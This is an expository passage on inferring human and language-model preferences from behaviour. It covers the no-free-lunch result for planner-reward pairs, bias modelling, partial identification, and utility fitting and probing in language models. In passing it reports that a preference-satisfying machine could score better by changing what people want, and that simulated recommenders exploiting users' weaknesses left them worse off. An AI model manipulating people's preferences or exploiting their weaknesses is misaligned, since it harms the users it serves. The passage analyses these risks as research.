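Scientists face a similar problem when they fit a curve to data, because infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of measurements. They normally choose a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations, doesn't exclude strange planners. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

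The fixed planner with zero rewards turns out to be almost as simple as any compatible pair can be:

1. Take the simplest compatible pair, and suppose that its program is a million bits long.
2. Add an instruction to run the planner on the reward function. The result is a program for the policy.
3. Add an instruction to ignore any reward function and follow this policy, and set all rewards to zero. The result is a program for the fixed planner and its zero rewards.

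If each addition takes 100 bits, the final program is at most 1,000,200 bits long. The same method works when a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, is paired with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person would do and 0 to everything else. Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs degenerate because they merely restate the policy.

Reversing what a person wants is also cheap. Define the planner −p as the one that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

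(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

so changing two signs turns any compatible pair into one with the opposite rewards.

This argument depends on the programming language. If a language were designed so that the correct pair had the one-character program "0" and every other pair had a very long one, the correct pair would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as running a planner or changing a sign take only short programs. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, since the fixed planner takes about as long to run as the policy. Limiting the complexity of the planner or the reward function alone doesn't help either, because each degenerate pair keeps one of the two very simple.

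But Occam's razor can still favour the correct pair when others are almost as simple. In its usual mathematical form, each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability. If the correct pair were the shortest and a degenerate pair were 200 bits longer, the degenerate pair would be improbable enough to ignore. The pair with reversed signs is harder to rule out. If reversing the signs took ten bits, that pair would be about a thousand times less probable than the correct one, but a small change to the description language could make it shorter.

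The case against Occam's razor therefore also depends on the claim that a pair most people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. A reasonable pair would have to specify every human bias and its strength. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and even change their minds about their own. Specifying a reasonable pair means answering all these questions, and the policy doesn't determine the answers.

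A reasonable pair of planner and reward function could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy, because human behaviour is itself very complex. If brains contain something like a reward function and a planner, describing these might be the shortest way to describe what people do. If people instead choose by habits, checklists and comparisons between attributes, the shortest description may contain no reward function, and we would have to decide which parts of it to count as what the person wants. The simplicity argument therefore depends partly on whether brains contain something like a reward function, which is also the question behind the search for a utility stage.

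### Assumptions that go beyond behaviour

People routinely judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and suggest that a few simple ones might be enough to infer the rest from data.

The most common assumption is that people are nearly rational. It excludes both the anti-rational planner and the fixed one, and it works well when people's mistakes are small and random, but badly when they are systematic. Suppose someone would enjoy an apple more than cake by 1 unit, but the smell of cake adds 3 units to its pull without making it more enjoyable. With logistic noise of 1, they take the cake 88 per cent of the time. A researcher who assumes near-rationality will conclude that the person values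 cake 2 units more than apples. This conclusion fits the choices perfectly, and observing more of them will make the researcher more confident in it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) likewise notes that if the agent doesn't choose in the way the method assumes, the method still has a well-defined reward function to estimate, but it may not be the agent's.

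Allowing for particular biases can reduce this error. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman estimated people's preferences together with biases such as hyperbolic discounting and short-sighted planning. Suppose someone takes a long detour to the fruit shop to avoid passing a bakery. If the model allows for temptation, a researcher can treat the detour as evidence that the person would rather have an apple, instead of having to explain it as a random slip or a fondness for walking.

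*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) applied this approach to language models. The models played three games in which what is good for one player can conflict with what is good for the group or the environment. The researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. At the same time, they estimated how far ahead it planned, how much it discounted later rounds, and how often it repeated its last action or acted at random. These estimates predicted new choices better than estimates that assumed optimal planning. Estimates from one game also helped to predict choices in the others, whereas preferences estimated from standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not do so consistently. Better prediction is a reason to prefer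 one account of the mistakes to another, but the researchers had to choose in advance which kinds of mistake to consider.

We can also learn people's biases from tasks where we know what they want, and then assume that they have the same biases elsewhere. If we pay people for each point they score in a game and they never plan more than two moves ahead, we can allow for that limit when we infer what they want from their behaviour elsewhere. This assumes that they wanted the points and that they plan the same way outside the game. Both assumptions are often plausible, but neither follows from how they played.

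Researchers can also use evidence such as speech. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the example of assuming that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this isn't good. If the cake eater says after every slice that they wish they'd had the apple, most of us would take this as evidence of what they want. But speaking is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too. An anti-rational planner could make people both say and do the opposite of what they want. To use what people say, we have to assume that they are usually sincere and know what they want.

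Converting what a person says into numbers can introduce further errors. Some systems ask a language model to estimate from those statements how much the person would pay for things, and then fit a utility function to the estimates. If the model's estimates are £12 for a mug and £8 for a book, it should also estimate that the person would pay £4 to swap the book for the mug. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such estimates agree with each other and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them.

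Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking at how the agent reaches its decision. In their example, Alice has a very strong hand at poker and has to call or fold. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think she will probably win, judging by the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think she will lose, judging by his confidence. These opposite goals lead to the same choice. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but only if we knew what the program's variables stood for. This is much harder to know for activity in a brain.

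Treating behaviour as a direct record of what people want can lead to recommendations that harm them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated websites that recommend one video a day. The simulated users were more likely to finish a video if it suited their tastes or used tricks they were susceptible to, such as cliff-hangers. When a system knew both their tastes and their weaknesses and tried to get them to finish, they did so about 77 per cent of the time. When a system always recommended the video they would like best, they finished only 46 per cent of the time. But on a scale where doing something else is worth 0, the first system's recommendations were worth about −2.4 to users and the second's about 3. The sizes of these effects depend on the simulation's assumptions, but getting users to finish videos would conflict with recommending what they like best whenever people finish videos for reasons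 other than enjoying them.

The problem gets worse if the machine can change the behaviour it learns from. Suppose an advertisement persuades someone who always took apples to take cake. The switch is compatible with a rational planner and a new preference for cake, but also with an unchanged preference for apples that the advertisement overrode. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine built to satisfy people's preferences could do better by its own measure if it made people want something easier to provide. To rule this out, its designers would have to decide which changes in behaviour count as changes in what the person wants.

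### Working with a set of rewards

Instead of trying to find the correct reward function, we can keep every one that fits and ask whether they agree about what to do. In economics and statistics, this is known as partial identification. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the truth. They propose choosing the action whose worst possible loss is smallest:

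choose x to minimise the maximum of L(r, x) over all r in the set,

where L(r, x) is what we would lose by choosing x if r were the true reward function. The size of this worst-case loss also shows how useful the observations are for a particular purpose.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a person has chosen cake over an apple. If we assume that they took the option with the higher reward, we know only that cake's reward is at least as high as the apple's. For some purposes this is enough:

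| Purpose | Safest choice | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bring them cake or an apple | Cake | 0 |
| Estimate how much more they value cake | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bring them cake or a biscuit | Toss a coin | 0.5 on average |

Every reward function in the set assigns cake at least as much reward as an apple, so the assistant can safely bring cake rather than an apple without knowing how much the person likes it. The same observation doesn't help the assistant choose between cake and a biscuit.

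The no-free-lunch theorem still applies to this approach, because we need an assumption about the planner to work out which rewards fit. But we can weaken the assumption gradually. Lazzati and Metelli allow for agents whose choices fall short of the best by up to some amount, t. If t is 0.2, the apple could be up to 0.2 better than the cake, so an assistant that brings cake loses at most 0.2. If t is 1, every reward function fits, and the assistant can't do better than toss a coin. So for many decisions we don't need to know exactly how people make mistakes, provided we can limit how far their choices fall short of the best.

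We can be as uncertain about an agent's beliefs as about its rewards, as with the person who bet on tails after three heads. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends partial identification to agents' models of the world, including their beliefs about cause and effect. It examines which actions an AI system might take in new circumstances, given our uncertainty about its model of the world, rather than trying to list every model that fits its past behaviour.

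### Utilities fitted to language models

Researchers have also fitted utility functions to the choices of language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a random utility model to the choices. It fitted the choices of larger language models better, and in the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. In answer to open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The fitted utilities for OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

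Replies to this work have questioned how far such preferences extend beyond the original test. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o ranked countries when it had to favour one, but answered "No preference" for every pair when allowed to. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) found meaningfully coherent preferences in only 5 of 48 combinations of model and type of trade-off. By contrast, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested 20 models that had to carry out the tasks they chose, and found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities that predicted 94 per cent of new choices, then told models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay or translation won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome only 51 per cent of the time,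 compared with 77 per cent for work done with an explicit instruction to try hard. Yet *Value Leakage* (2026) found that the recipient of a donation affected how long models persisted with the task that led to it. A fitted utility may therefore predict some of a model's other behaviour, but researchers have to test this for each kind of behaviour.

There is also evidence from inside the models. Mazeika and colleagues predicted the fitted utilities using linear probes, which take a weighted sum of a model's internal activity, and found that the probes were more accurate in larger models. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested whether this activity affects choices. They trained a probe on the activity of Google's Gemma-3-27B as it processed single tasks, with no alternative present, and the probe's predictions had a correlation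 of 0.87 with the utilities of new tasks. When they shifted the model's activity along the probe's direction, raising it for one task and lowering it for the other, the model's chance of choosing the first task rose to about 99 per cent. Reversing the shift lowered it to about 1 per cent, while shifts in a random direction had no effect. When they told the model to play an evil character, the probe scored harmful tasks above harmless ones, so it wasn't just detecting what the tasks were about.

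Besides consistent choices, these experiments identify internal activity that tracks how favourably the model treats a task and that can change what it chooses, but they don't show that the model gives each task a single total. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) studied probes that predict which of two replies a person preferred, and pointed out that a linear probe can't distinguish a value for each reply from a comparison between them. Tversky's two models agree for the same reason when the difference functions are linear. Also, if Gemma represented only how good a task was in several separate respects, the probe could add these into a total that Gemma never computes. Shifting activity along the probe's direction would then make Gemma represent the task as better in all those respects at once, and a model that compared tasks one respect at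 a time would choose it too.
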